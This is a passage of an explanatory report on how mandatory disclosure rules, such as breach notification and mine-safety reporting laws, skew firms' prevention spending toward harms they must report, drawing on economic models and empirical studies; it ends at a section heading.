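# How Mandatory Disclosure Rules Affect Which Risks Firms Invest in Preventing

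## What disclosure rules require firms to report

A disclosure rule legally requires a firm to tell the public, the people affected, investors or an authority about a harm, a risk or a measure of performance. Most large firms are subject to several. A retailer that loses its customers' card numbers has to write to those customers, a company with shares on a stock exchange has to publish its accounts, and American employers have to log serious injuries to their workers. *Optimizing Breach Notification* (Verstraete and Zarsky, 2021) places rules of this kind between strict regulation and inaction. A government that relies on them lets the firm choose how to prevent harm, requires it to tell certain people when something has gone wrong, and counts largely on their reaction to give the firm a reason to invest in prevention.

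Every disclosure rule leaves some harms out. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company told only its staff and board because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. A firm with a limited budget may spend its prevention money on the harms it must report and neglect those it can keep private. Researchers have looked for this pattern in data security, nursing homes, workplace safety and financial reporting, with mixed results. Some found that firms neglected unreported areas, some found that those areas improved too, and others found that firms hardly responded at all.

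### The parts of a rule

Verstraete and Zarsky observe that nearly all data breach laws follow one template, in which legislators decide which information to protect, what counts as a breach, whom firms must tell, how quickly, and with what exceptions. With small changes, the same five choices apply to other disclosure rules. The *trigger* is the set of conditions under which a firm must report an event. An *exemption* is a condition that removes this duty. The *audience* is whoever receives the report, the *deadline* is the time allowed for reporting, and the *penalty* is what the firm risks by failing to report or reporting falsely.

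Disclosure rules usually penalize firms for failing to report a harm. Other laws may punish the harm itself, but a firm that reports promptly has complied with the disclosure rule. The disclosure can still hurt the firm if customers leave, investors sell, or regulators start asking questions. Which events a rule requires firms to report, and to whom, therefore strongly influences which harms become expensive.

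### California's breach notification law

In April 2002 hackers broke into California's state payroll system, and the state waited more than two weeks before telling its employees (Savin, 2003, *Report security breaches*). That August the state legislature passed a breach notification bill by 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate (Plural, 2002, *SB 1386*). It took effect on 1 July 2003 and was the first law of its kind in the United States.

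Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), a business must disclose a breach when it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired computerised personal data. The act defines personal data narrowly, as a person's name together with a social security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or an account or card number with the code needed to use it. The act therefore does not require a business to disclose an attack that only copies its product designs or shuts down its network for a week.

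The main exemption covered encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key, and it affected what firms bought. The act also excused an employee who acquired data in good faith for the firm's purposes. Firms had to notify the California residents whose data the intruder took, but not the state. They had to notify the media only if they used substitute notice, which the act allowed when letters would cost more than $250,000 or more than 500,000 people were affected. The deadline was loose. Firms had to give notice in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and they got extra time if the police asked for it. A customer injured by a violation could sue for damages, and a court could order the business to comply.

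California has since widened most of this. The current statute, reproduced in full on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 446*, 2025), also covers medical, health insurance, biometric and genetic data, passport numbers, licence plate records, and usernames with their passwords. Encryption no longer excuses a firm if the thief also took the key and could use it. A firm that notifies more than 500 residents must send a sample of the notice to the state's Attorney General. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025) dates the newest change to 1 January 2026. That change gives firms 30 days to notify residents, though they may take longer to establish the scope of the breach or to help the police.

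The old wording allowed long delays. Among California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates of both the breach and the notice, only about 10% would have met a 30-day limit, according to *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer advocate that supported the change. *Data Breach Notification Laws* also describes a weaker remedy than the 2002 act seems to offer, in which action is brought under the state's unfair competition law, civil penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, and individuals can recover money they lost but not damages.

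No state besides California had a comparable data breach disclosure law in force until 2005. Other states then followed quickly, and Murciano-Goroff (2019) notes in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* that they all used California's law as a template. The last two state laws, in Alabama and South Dakota, took effect in 2018, according to the National Law Review. There is still no general federal law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the state laws as amounting to a nationwide rule with variations. It says they define personal data narrowly because they arose mainly to warn people about identity theft.

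The variations matter to anyone asking what a firm can keep quiet. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026:

| Feature of the law | Jurisdictions out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Deadline in days (30 to 60) for telling consumers | 20 |
| Duty to report to the Attorney General or another state agency | 36 |
| Public online portal of the reported breaches | 21 |
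| Explicit right for individuals to sue | 24 |
| Paper records fully covered | 9 |
| Exemption for financial institutions that comply with federal rules | 42 |

In most U.S. states, state law does not require a shop to report the theft of paper staff records, even if they include social security numbers. Banks report incidents to their federal regulators, but the regulators do not publish them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. As Verstraete and Zarsky describe it, the GDPR protects almost any information about an identifiable person, counts accidental loss or destruction as a breach, and gives a firm 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The firm must tell the affected individuals only when the breach puts them at high risk.

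### Financial reports, injuries and quality of care

Breach laws require a report only after an event, whereas financial reporting mostly follows a regular schedule. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. They file one each year with audited accounts and one after each of the first three quarters with unaudited accounts, according to the agency's investor guides *Form 10-K* and *Form 10-Q*. They use another form to report specified events between those dates, such as a bankruptcy. The filings are intended for investors, but anyone can read them online. Smaller and newer companies face lighter requirements rather than outright exemptions, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the figures, according to the SEC's *Exchange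 Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting*, proposed in May 2026, would let companies file one half-year report instead of the quarterly ones.

Rules on injuries mix the two designs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires most employers with more than ten workers to log every work-related injury that leads to death, time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. They must post a yearly summary where staff can see it, and many must also send their figures to OSHA. Employers must report a death to the agency within eight hours and an amputation or hospital stay within 24 hours, and OSHA can fine those that miss the deadline. Employers do not have to log near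 misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, however serious the harm would have been.

Reporting on the quality of care differs again because it covers performance, good or bad. Since 2002 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that oversees the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, has published measures for individual nursing homes nationwide, based on the homes' own regular assessments of their residents. These measures include the share of residents with pressure sores but not the kindness of staff, which may matter just as much to a family choosing a home.

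### What the rules are for

Legislators and scholars give two main reasons for disclosure rules. The first is to let people protect themselves. The findings that open California's 2002 act are almost entirely about identity theft, described there as one of the state's fastest growing crimes, and about victims' need to act quickly to limit the damage. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of the latest amendment, lists changing passwords, watching accounts and freezing credit as steps a warned person can take. Similarly, investors who read company accounts can take their money elsewhere, and families who compare nursing homes can move their relatives.

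The other reason is to make firms prevent the harm in the first place. The findings in the 2002 act do not mention it, but Murciano-Goroff holds that California's legislators also meant to shame firms with poor security, and that by raising the cost of a breach they gave firms more reason to invest against one. Verstraete and Zarsky call this aim deterrence. (They add two further aims, supplying regulators and experts with information and respecting the autonomy of the people affected.)

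Deterring firms and helping victims protect themselves call for different disclosure rules. Verstraete and Zarsky argue that deterrence requires broad definitions, few exceptions and as much publicity as possible. The deadline can be looser, they say, because the firm's reputation will suffer whenever the news comes out. Someone whose card number is for sale needs to know within the week, but a private letter is enough. Heavy publicity also gives firms a reason to hide breaches, which would leave victims uninformed.

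### Reportable and unreportable harms

A harm is *reportable* under a rule if it meets the rule's trigger and *unreportable* otherwise. A firm may still choose to report an unreportable harm. The same loss can be reportable in one place and unreportable in another, as with the filing cabinet.

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year protecting customer data and $1 million protecting trade secrets, and a new law requires it to report losses of customer data. If the firm raises the customer-data budget to $1.6 million and leaves the other alone, the share spent on the reportable harm rises from 50% to about 62%. This is a *skew*, a shift in the mix of prevention spending toward reportable harms, whatever happens to the total. The trade secrets are no less safe than before. If the firm instead funds part of the increase by cutting the trade-secret budget to $600,000, and trade secrets become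 easier to steal as a result, the law has caused *crowding out*, a fall in protection against unreportable harms caused by the duty to report others. The extra $600,000 might also buy stricter login checks for the whole network, which make both customer data and trade secrets harder to steal. This is a *spillover*, a rise in protection against unreportable harms because the same measures guard against both. Skew describes spending and the other two terms describe protection, so a skew can occur with crowding out, with spillover, or with neither.

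Judging whether the new mix is worse still requires a benchmark, usually the total cost to society, which is what firms spend on prevention plus the harm that still occurs, whoever bears it. *Over-protection* means spending more on preventing a harm than would minimise that total, and *under-protection* means spending less. Customers bear much of the harm when their data is stolen, so a firm left to itself has reason to spend too little on protecting it. A stolen trade secret mostly hurts the firm, so the firm has reason to protect it even without a law. A shift toward protecting customer data may therefore correct earlier under-protection, and even some crowding out of trade-secret protection could be tolerable if firms had been over-protecting their trade secrets.

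The argument is much weaker when the harm that firms need not report also falls on outsiders. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. If they are stolen, the developer loses a valuable asset, but the model may also reach people who will misuse it, and the developer does not bear all of that harm. Weights are not personal data, so stealing only the weights does not trigger breach notification laws like California's. Those laws also don't apply when a developer discovers that its model has a dangerous capability, an ability that could help cause severe harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, because nothing has been stolen. Firms may already do too little to prevent both harms, and any crowding out would then make the problem worse.

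### How researchers measure the effect of a rule

Many of the studies that test for these effects use *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same time in a group that is not. Murciano-Goroff used it to study the 2002 act, comparing how current the web server software was at companies with headquarters in California and at companies based elsewhere, before and after the law. If the Californian companies' software had become three months newer and the other companies' two months newer, the estimated effect of the law would have been one month. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law does not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is hard to satisfy here because a company in Ohio with customers in California also had to obey the law.

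## How a duty to report changes a firm's prevention budget

Two economic models help explain why a duty to report one harm might change how much a firm spends on preventing another, though neither deals with disclosure rules directly. One describes how much a firm should spend on protecting a single asset, and the other how a worker divides attention between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

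### Protecting a single asset

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The firm knows how much a breach would cost it, how likely an attack is, and the information's *vulnerability*, which is the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more. Extra spending can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the chance that one occurs.

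Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar of security spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount makes the information perfectly safe. The firm's net benefit is [v − S(z, v)] × L − z. Here z is spending, v is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds before the firm spends z, S(z, v) is that probability afterward, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. The best amount to spend rises with L.

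Getting numbers out of the model requires a formula for S. One of the two that Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how well the spending works. The best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, or 25% if β is 1. If L is no more than 1/(αβv), even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing.

In their other formula, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With a loss L of $400,000 and one particular value of α, the firm spends nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Their example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting is the news that a company wants to sell one of its businesses, because too many people could leak it. A disclosure rule might therefore make a loss much more expensive without prompting the firm to prevent it. If L doubled to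 $800,000, the firm would start to protect information with a vulnerability of 80%, but it would still spend nothing at 90%.

A duty to report raises L, the firm's loss from a breach. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) models this increase. In the model, a firm whose breach stays private pays only to investigate it. A firm that discloses a breach also pays to notify people, loses reputation, and bears part of its customers' losses through lawsuits.

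### Two assets, one of them reportable

Suppose a firm holds two assets, A and B, such as customer data and trade secrets. Each has a 0.25/(1 + z) probability of being breached in a given year, where z is what the firm spends to protect that asset, in millions of dollars. This is Gordon and Loeb's first formula with α and β both set to 1. A breach of either asset costs the firm $64 million.

With no spending, the expected loss on each asset is a quarter of $64 million, or $16 million. For each asset, the firm therefore chooses spending of z million dollars to minimize 16/(1 + z) + z. An extra million reduces the expected loss by about 16/(1 + z)² million, which equals one million when z is 3. The firm spends $3 million each on A and B, and each has a breach probability of 6.25%.

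Suppose a law requires the firm to report breaches of A, and the publicity adds $80 million to the loss. A breach of A now costs $144 million, a quarter of which is $36 million. The same calculation gives 36/(1 + z)² = 1, so 1 + z is 6 and the firm spends $5 million on A. The calculation for B hasn't changed, so the firm still spends $3 million on it. The budget is now skewed toward A, whose share rises from 50% to 62.5%, but B is as safe as before.

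(The scale of the spending is plausible, but the risk is not. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that a firm with $2 billion in sales might spend about $5 million a year on information security, and put the probability that any given firm suffers a breach below 1%. The higher probabilities here keep the arithmetic simple.)

B is unaffected only because the firm can find another $2 million. If the two assets competed for the same money or people, B would be affected too. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of competition between tasks. An employer pays a worker partly for measured results, and the worker decides how to divide attention between several tasks. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity,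 creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best reward for the measured task depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes or complements for the worker. If nobody can measure the second task at all, the best reward for the first is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, and C₂₂ shows how quickly the second task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reward the measured task less than it would otherwise deserve. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should reward it more. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough and the two compete strongly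 enough, the best reward is zero or even negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder chasing the bonus would stop paying attention to detail.

A legislator deciding on a disclosure rule is in a similar position to the employer. Publicity about breaches of A is the reward scheme, and protecting B is the task that nobody outside the firm can observe. The comparison is not exact. Most of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns how companies pay people, such as the finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. A firm also loses money when B is breached, so it has some reason to protect B without any law. (Their model does allow for something similar, because the worker does a certain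 amount of work without being paid extra for it.)

Suppose the firm's security budget is fixed at 6. The firm will move money between A and B until the last dollar saves the same amount on each. If it spends a on A and b on B, this means 36/(1 + a)² = 16/(1 + b)². Taking square roots gives 6/(1 + a) = 4/(1 + b), so 1 + a must be 1.5 times 1 + b. Since a and b add up to 6, 1 + a and 1 + b add up to 8, which makes them 4.8 and 3.2. The firm therefore spends 3.8 on A and 2.2 on B. By drawing money away from B, the duty to report A raises B's breach probability from 6.25% to 7.8%.

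The result reverses if one control, such as stricter login checks, protects both assets. Before the law, the firm chooses spending z to minimise 32/(1 + z) + z, because the same spending reduces both expected losses. It spends 4.66, and each asset has a breach probability of 4.4%. After the law, the combined expected loss without any spending rises to 36 + 16 = 52. The firm spends 6.21, and both probabilities fall to 3.5%, which is a spillover benefit for B. If the budget were fixed at 4.66, the law would change nothing, because the firm would have no other project to take money from.

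### Counting the losses of outsiders

So far the example has counted only the firm's own losses. Suppose a breach of A costs everyone affected a total of $100 million, and a breach of B costs them $400 million. The same method gives the spending that minimises the total cost to society. For A, 25/(1 + z)² = 1 gives $4 million, and for B, 100/(1 + z)² = 1 gives $9 million.

Before the law, the firm under-protects both assets by spending $3 million on each. If its budget is unlimited, the law makes it spend $5 million on A, which is more than the best amount of $4 million. It still spends only $3 million on B, a third of the best amount. The table shows all the cases in millions of dollars. The last column adds the firm's spending to everyone's expected losses from breaches. It leaves out the $80 million, assuming that the customers a firm loses go to its rivals.

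| Case | Spending on A | Spending on B | Breach probability, A | Breach probability, B | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 3 | 3 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 37.3 |
| Duty to report A, no budget limit | 5 | 3 | 4.2% | 6.25% | 37.2 |
| Duty to report A, budget fixed at 6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.2% | 7.8% | 42.5 |
| One shared control, no duty | 4.66 for both | 4.66 for both | 4.4% | 4.4% | 26.8 |
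| One shared control, duty to report A | 6.21 for both | 6.21 for both | 3.5% | 3.5% | 23.5 |
| Best for society, separate controls | 4 | 9 | 5% | 2.5% | 28.0 |

Over-protecting A does little harm. With no budget limit, the law leaves society very slightly better off than before, because spending 5 on A is about as good as spending 4 and better than spending 3. With a fixed budget, A isn't over-protected, since the firm spends 3.8 on it, just below the ideal 4. Nearly all the damage in that case comes from B, where a small increase in risk does outsiders a lot of harm.

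The best reporting penalty in this example depends heavily on the firm's circumstances. With separate controls and no budget limit, it is $36 million, which raises the firm's loss from a breach of A to the $100 million that society loses. With one shared control, it is $372 million, because the firm then has to take account of the losses from both assets. With a fixed budget of 6, the best division for society is about 1.7 for A and 4.3 for B, so the firm should move money from A to B. Any penalty for A makes things worse, so the best one is zero. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about substitutes in another setting. A legislator who does not know whether firms face a budget limit cannot tell from this model whether a reporting penalty should be large or small.

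### What decides the outcome

Budgets in real firms are neither completely fixed nor unlimited. If the firm in the example raised its security budget by $1 million after the law instead of $2 million, it would spend $4.4 million on A and $2.6 million on B, and B would still be less safe than before. A firm that sets its security budget as a percentage of its IT spending would probably behave more like a firm with a fixed budget, at least for a year or two. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme gave their model firm a fixed total budget but allowed it to move money from production to security. Under that assumption, a reporting duty can increase security spending without taking money from other security projects.

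Scarce staff can have the same effect as scarce money. Suppose a new law leads every firm in a state to look for security specialists, making all protection 20% more expensive. Even a firm with no budget limit would then buy less protection for B, raising B's breach probability from 6.25% to about 6.8%. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, so that a strong reward for the measured work does not distract anyone from the rest. A firm could copy this by giving trade secrets their own team, but that would help only if managers did not then cut the team's budget.

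Whether controls are shared depends partly on the technology and partly on the law. Prompt software updates and better login checks protect almost everything on a network, whereas encrypting the customer database protects only that database. A rule that exempts encrypted data from reporting therefore rewards a control that does little to protect trade secrets. Gordon and Loeb left shared controls out of their model and named this as a limitation. Farrow and Szanton (2016) extended the model in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* to cover shared controls, external effects, and the possibility that protecting one target diverts attackers to another.

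The size of the penalty matters more when the firm's budget is fixed than when it can expand. If the budget has no limit, spending on A grows only with the square root of the loss. With a budget fixed at 6, raising the penalty from $80 million to $512 million would leave 5 for A and 1 for B, and B's breach probability would double to 12.5%. A tiny penalty changes almost nothing for either asset.

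Firms can also reduce the penalty after a breach, for example with prompt letters, call centres and free credit monitoring. If a firm could spend $10 million on such measures and cut the rest of the penalty from $80 million to $26 million, the duty would add only $36 million to its loss, and it would spend 4 on preventing a breach of A instead of 5. Romanosky and colleagues found that it is best for a firm to bear some but not all of its customers' losses, because customers can also protect themselves and have less reason to do so if the firm pays for everything.

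Some of the new money may go to detecting breaches instead of preventing them, because a firm can report only the breaches it finds. Laube and Böhme modelled rules that require firms to report breaches to an authority, with audits and fines to enforce them. Firms in the model are fined for unreported breaches even if they did not know about them. In this model, firms spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, compared with what would be best for all firms together. The balance between the two depends on how strictly the authority enforces the rules.

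Making B reportable as well would undo the crowding out, but if the firm's budget is fixed, neither asset would be safer than it was at the start. If breaches of both assets carried the $80 million penalty, a firm with a fixed budget of 6 would return to spending 3 on each, while a firm with no limit would spend 5 on each.

Publicity could also discourage prevention. *Modelling a firm's decision to report a theft of trade secrets* (Basu Choudhary and Searle, 2017) considers a security agency that wants to investigate thefts from well-protected firms but cannot see how well a firm protects itself. If every theft becomes public anyway, all firms report, and the agency may give every report low priority if it believes most firms have weak security. Firms then have less reason to pay for strong security. If unreported thefts stay secret, only well-protected firms report, and the agency takes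 every report seriously. The model takes firms' security levels as given, so the effect on investment is Basu Choudhary and Searle's conjecture, and they still see reporting requirements as a possible way to encourage investment.

The last factor is who bears the loss when B is breached. In the example, a firm that would lose no more than $4 million from a breach of B would spend nothing on protecting it, whether outsiders would lose $400 million or $4 billion. Gordon and Loeb warned that their model does not cover catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets, mainly because it assumes firms are risk-neutral, and firms facing a very large loss would not be. Their formulas therefore cannot be used to work out how much a firm should spend on preventing a catastrophe.

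### What would count as evidence

A's share of spending rises in the example even when spending on B stays the same, so a rising share is not enough to show crowding out. Spending on B can also fall for other reasons. For example, a firm might cancel a separate project to protect its trade secrets because a new login system protects them better. Crowding out can also happen while the total budget grows, as it did at the firm that raised its budget by $1 million but still cut spending on B.

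The most convincing evidence would be a difference-in-differences study that found a fall in a direct measure of protection against B, such as how quickly firms fix weaknesses in the systems that hold their trade secrets. As the model predicts, the fall should be larger in firms with tight budgets, firms facing large reporting penalties, and firms whose two assets need separate controls. If firms with plenty of cash showed the same fall as firms with none, the cause would more likely be something other than competition for money.

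If protection for A improves in firms with tight budgets and protection for B does not get worse, that is evidence against crowding out. If protection for A does not change, the test is uninformative, because the firms may not have cared about the penalty. Researchers also need to know what their measure covers. Murciano-Goroff studied web server software, which helps protect most of what a firm keeps online. Newer software therefore points to a possible spillover, but it cannot show whether the firm neglected something else.

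Counting breaches is much less reliable. Firms do not have to report breaches of B, so researchers often cannot see them, and breaches of A may appear to rise because firms have started looking for them. Attackers may also move from A to B once A becomes harder to steal. If attacks on B rose by a quarter and the firm kept spending 3, B's breach probability would rise to 7.8%, the same as in the fixed-budget case, even though the firm had not cut anything. Even with perfect records, a study would need about 4,200 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6.25% and 7.8% in one year of data.

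If a law raises the wages of security specialists everywhere, a difference-in-differences study will understate the law's effect, because the comparison firms that the law doesn't cover will also protect B less.

Nursing homes are a better test in one respect, because researchers can observe some aspects of care that the report cards leave out. Interviews with security chiefs are weaker evidence about outcomes, but a security chief may know which project lost funding when a new law came in.

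## How much disclosure costs a firm, and when hiding is cheaper than preventing

The two-asset example assumed that every breach of A becomes public and costs the firm an extra $80 million. A real firm expects some breaches to stay private, so it multiplies the penalty by the chance that a breach will become public. If that chance is 20%, the expected penalty is $16 million, and the firm spends about $3.5 million on protecting A, only slightly more than the $3 million it spent before the law. With a fixed budget of $6 million, protecting A then crowds out about $0.2 million of spending on B, roughly a quarter of what it would crowd out if every breach became public.

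How much a disclosure rule skews a firm's spending depends on the cost and likelihood of a report. Researchers have mostly measured these separately, in different industries.

### What a report costs

Breach notification laws are based on the assumption that customers will leave a firm that loses their data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests this assumption on Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain in the United States. In 2014 hackers entered its network with a login stolen from a supplier, installed malware on store registers, and copied about 56 million card numbers over several months. A journalist broke the news on 2 September. That month Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs, but did not mention losing customers.

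Hydari and colleagues studied debit card payments that one large bank processed for 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, including nine weeks before news of the breach. Every store belonged to the breached company, so they had no unaffected stores for comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, where angry customers could easily shop elsewhere, with the 114 stores farther away. Sales changed similarly in both groups, and the result was the same for every distance cutoff from one to six miles.

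The test could have missed a moderate loss, because the margins of error allow for a relative fall of up to 16% in sales and about 5% in visits. It also could not detect a loss that hit all the stores equally. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of a retailer with several sales channels, where customers reacted more strongly. Customers of the breached channel spent less there, moved to the retailer's other channels, and gradually came back.

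Share prices have often fallen after disclosure too. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, cite one estimate that they fall by 0.6% on the day a company discloses a privacy breach, another that they fall by 2.1% within two days, and a study that found no significant effect. A 0.6% fall would take $60 million off the market value of a $10 billion company. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, cite a study in which the loss faded over time.

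The best evidence that publicity alone can be costly comes from mining. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, that requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a special report within four business days. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had already been posting the same records on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site.

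*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners file with the SEC to 23,533 mines whose owners do not, from 2002 to 2013. After the disclosure law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the SEC filers' mines relative to the others.

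The improvement had a price. At coal mines, the only ones with reliable output data, workers produced 7.1% less coal per hour relative to the comparison mines. Christensen and colleagues assumed a wage of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton, which makes labour about 12.5% of revenue, so the lost output cost roughly 0.9% of revenue. (Their abstract and the summary in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself.)

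Mine owners have to include only serious citations in their filings, but minor citations fell too. Christensen and colleagues looked at minor citations to check whether inspectors were sparing companies embarrassment by recording serious violations as minor ones, which would have made minor citations rise. The effect was also no larger or smaller at companies that had trouble raising money. This is some evidence against tight budgets forcing companies to choose between preventing serious and minor violations, although a mine that tidies up for its inspectors will probably get fewer citations of both kinds.

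A law that follows a disaster is hard to evaluate, because public anger might have pushed large listed companies to improve anyway. Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier mine safety law, which was passed in 2006 after another disaster and applied equally to all mines. Mines owned by listed companies responded to it in the same way as other mines, so listed companies do not seem to have been more sensitive to public anger in general.

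An imminent danger order seems to cost a company more when investors see it in a filing. Before the law, investors did not react when the agency posted an order on its website. Afterwards, when the company also had to report the order in a filing, its shares fell by about 0.7% over five days. According to Chicago Booth, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the website. The price falls are small, and some of the estimates are only marginally significant.

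Firms can also spend money on limiting the damage from disclosing a breach. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* studies 2,675 American companies from 1996 to 2018 and compares those at high and low risk of cyberattack as states adopted disclosure laws. The high-risk companies increased their social responsibility work by more, mainly those with money to spare. Companies with better social responsibility records also saw their share prices fall less when they announced a breach. The extra work did not replace investment in IT, but some of the money firms spent in response to the laws went to their reputations, which does not make data harder to steal.

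### How firms responded to breach laws

Murciano-Goroff's data on web server software cover 213,810 companies, but the estimate for California's 2002 law uses only about 14,000 of them. These are local businesses, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing facilities, that ran their websites on Apache, a free program that did not update itself. The comparison firms were in other states and probably had no customers in California, so the law is unlikely to have applied to them.

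After the law, the Californian firms' software was about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been, a 1.7% improvement on an average age of 19 months. Other ways of handling firms that hid their software version in the analysis gave estimates as high as 2.8%. Firms with more than 250 employees responded more, with software 6.6% to 7.9% newer. Murciano-Goroff found no effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but the data for that program show only major versions and so miss small security updates. All the estimates rest on a single state, and anything else that changed for Californian firms at the time could have contributed.

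An improvement of this size would barely change the number of breaches. Murciano-Goroff also estimated how the age of a company's software relates to the odds that hackers successfully attack its website in a given year, and found a coefficient of 0.17 on the logarithm of age. Software that is 1.7% newer therefore goes with odds about 0.3% lower. Even the largest improvement, which was among the bigger firms, goes with odds only 1.4% lower. Murciano-Goroff reads the coefficient as an 18.5% rise in the odds for each extra month, but because it applies to the logarithm, the odds rise that much when the software is about 2.7 times as old. These figures are correlations, and hackers can also get into a company by routes other than its web servers.

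Vaaler and Greenwood tested directly whether disclosure laws reduce breaches. Using Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of breaches, they counted the incidents and exposed records in each state for each year from 2005 to 2019, and compared states before and after their laws took effect. They found no significant change in either number. Breaches by outside hackers did not fall, and neither did those that employees caused by mistake. Laws that let individuals sue were no more effective than the others.

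They describe the results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning the data are good enough to rule out any effect that matters. That seems too strong. They treated any effect on the number of breaches smaller than 6.75 per state per year as negligible, but the average state had only about 12, so a law that halved the number of breaches would have counted as negligible. The table gives 95% confidence ranges, calculated from the published standard errors.

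| Study | What it measured | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydari and colleagues | Sales at stores near a rival, relative to other stores | 0% | −16% to +19% |
| Hydari and colleagues | Visits to those stores, relative to other stores | +1% | −5% to +7% |
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of web server software | −1.7% | −3.0% to −0.4% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Number of reported breaches | −4% | −24% to +21% |
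| Vaaler and Greenwood | Number of records exposed | +16% | −71% to +356% |

A fall in breaches of 0.3%, or even 10%, would be far too small for Vaaler and Greenwood to detect, so their finding does not conflict with Murciano-Goroff's. Their records begin in 2005, when California's law was two years old and eleven other states were adopting theirs. Because the data include no earlier years for those twelve states, the study cannot show what the first laws achieved.

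Studies of identity theft have found larger effects. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used reports to the US Federal Trade Commission to estimate that the laws cut identity theft by 6.1% on average. Later writers disagree about what this figure covers. Murciano-Goroff describes it as a fall in all identity theft, while Bisogni and colleagues describe it as a fall in the theft that breaches cause. Romanosky and colleagues say company breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so a 6.1% fall in the total would mean that theft from breaches fell by at least 17%. If the figure covers only theft from breaches, the total fell by at most about 2%.

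The estimate also seems to depend on the data and method. A 2008 draft, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no statistically significant effect. Vaaler and Greenwood found a significant fall in the scale of identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but none over the whole period to 2019. The design of a law may also matter. In *Essays on U.S. Data Protection Law & Policy*, Kesari (2020) compared medical identity theft in California with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before California revised its law in 2016. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, this work found a significant fall after the revision. They also cite a later national study by Kesari, in which the effects of state laws ranged from significant falls to significant rises.

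Identity theft can fall even if firms prevent nothing, because customers who get a breach letter can protect themselves. A 6.1% fall could therefore happen with hardly any change in firms' security. It shows that some people used the warnings, but it is weak evidence of where firms spent their prevention money. Some firms did respond by encrypting customer data, which Murciano-Goroff's measure would not detect.

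### Which breaches become public

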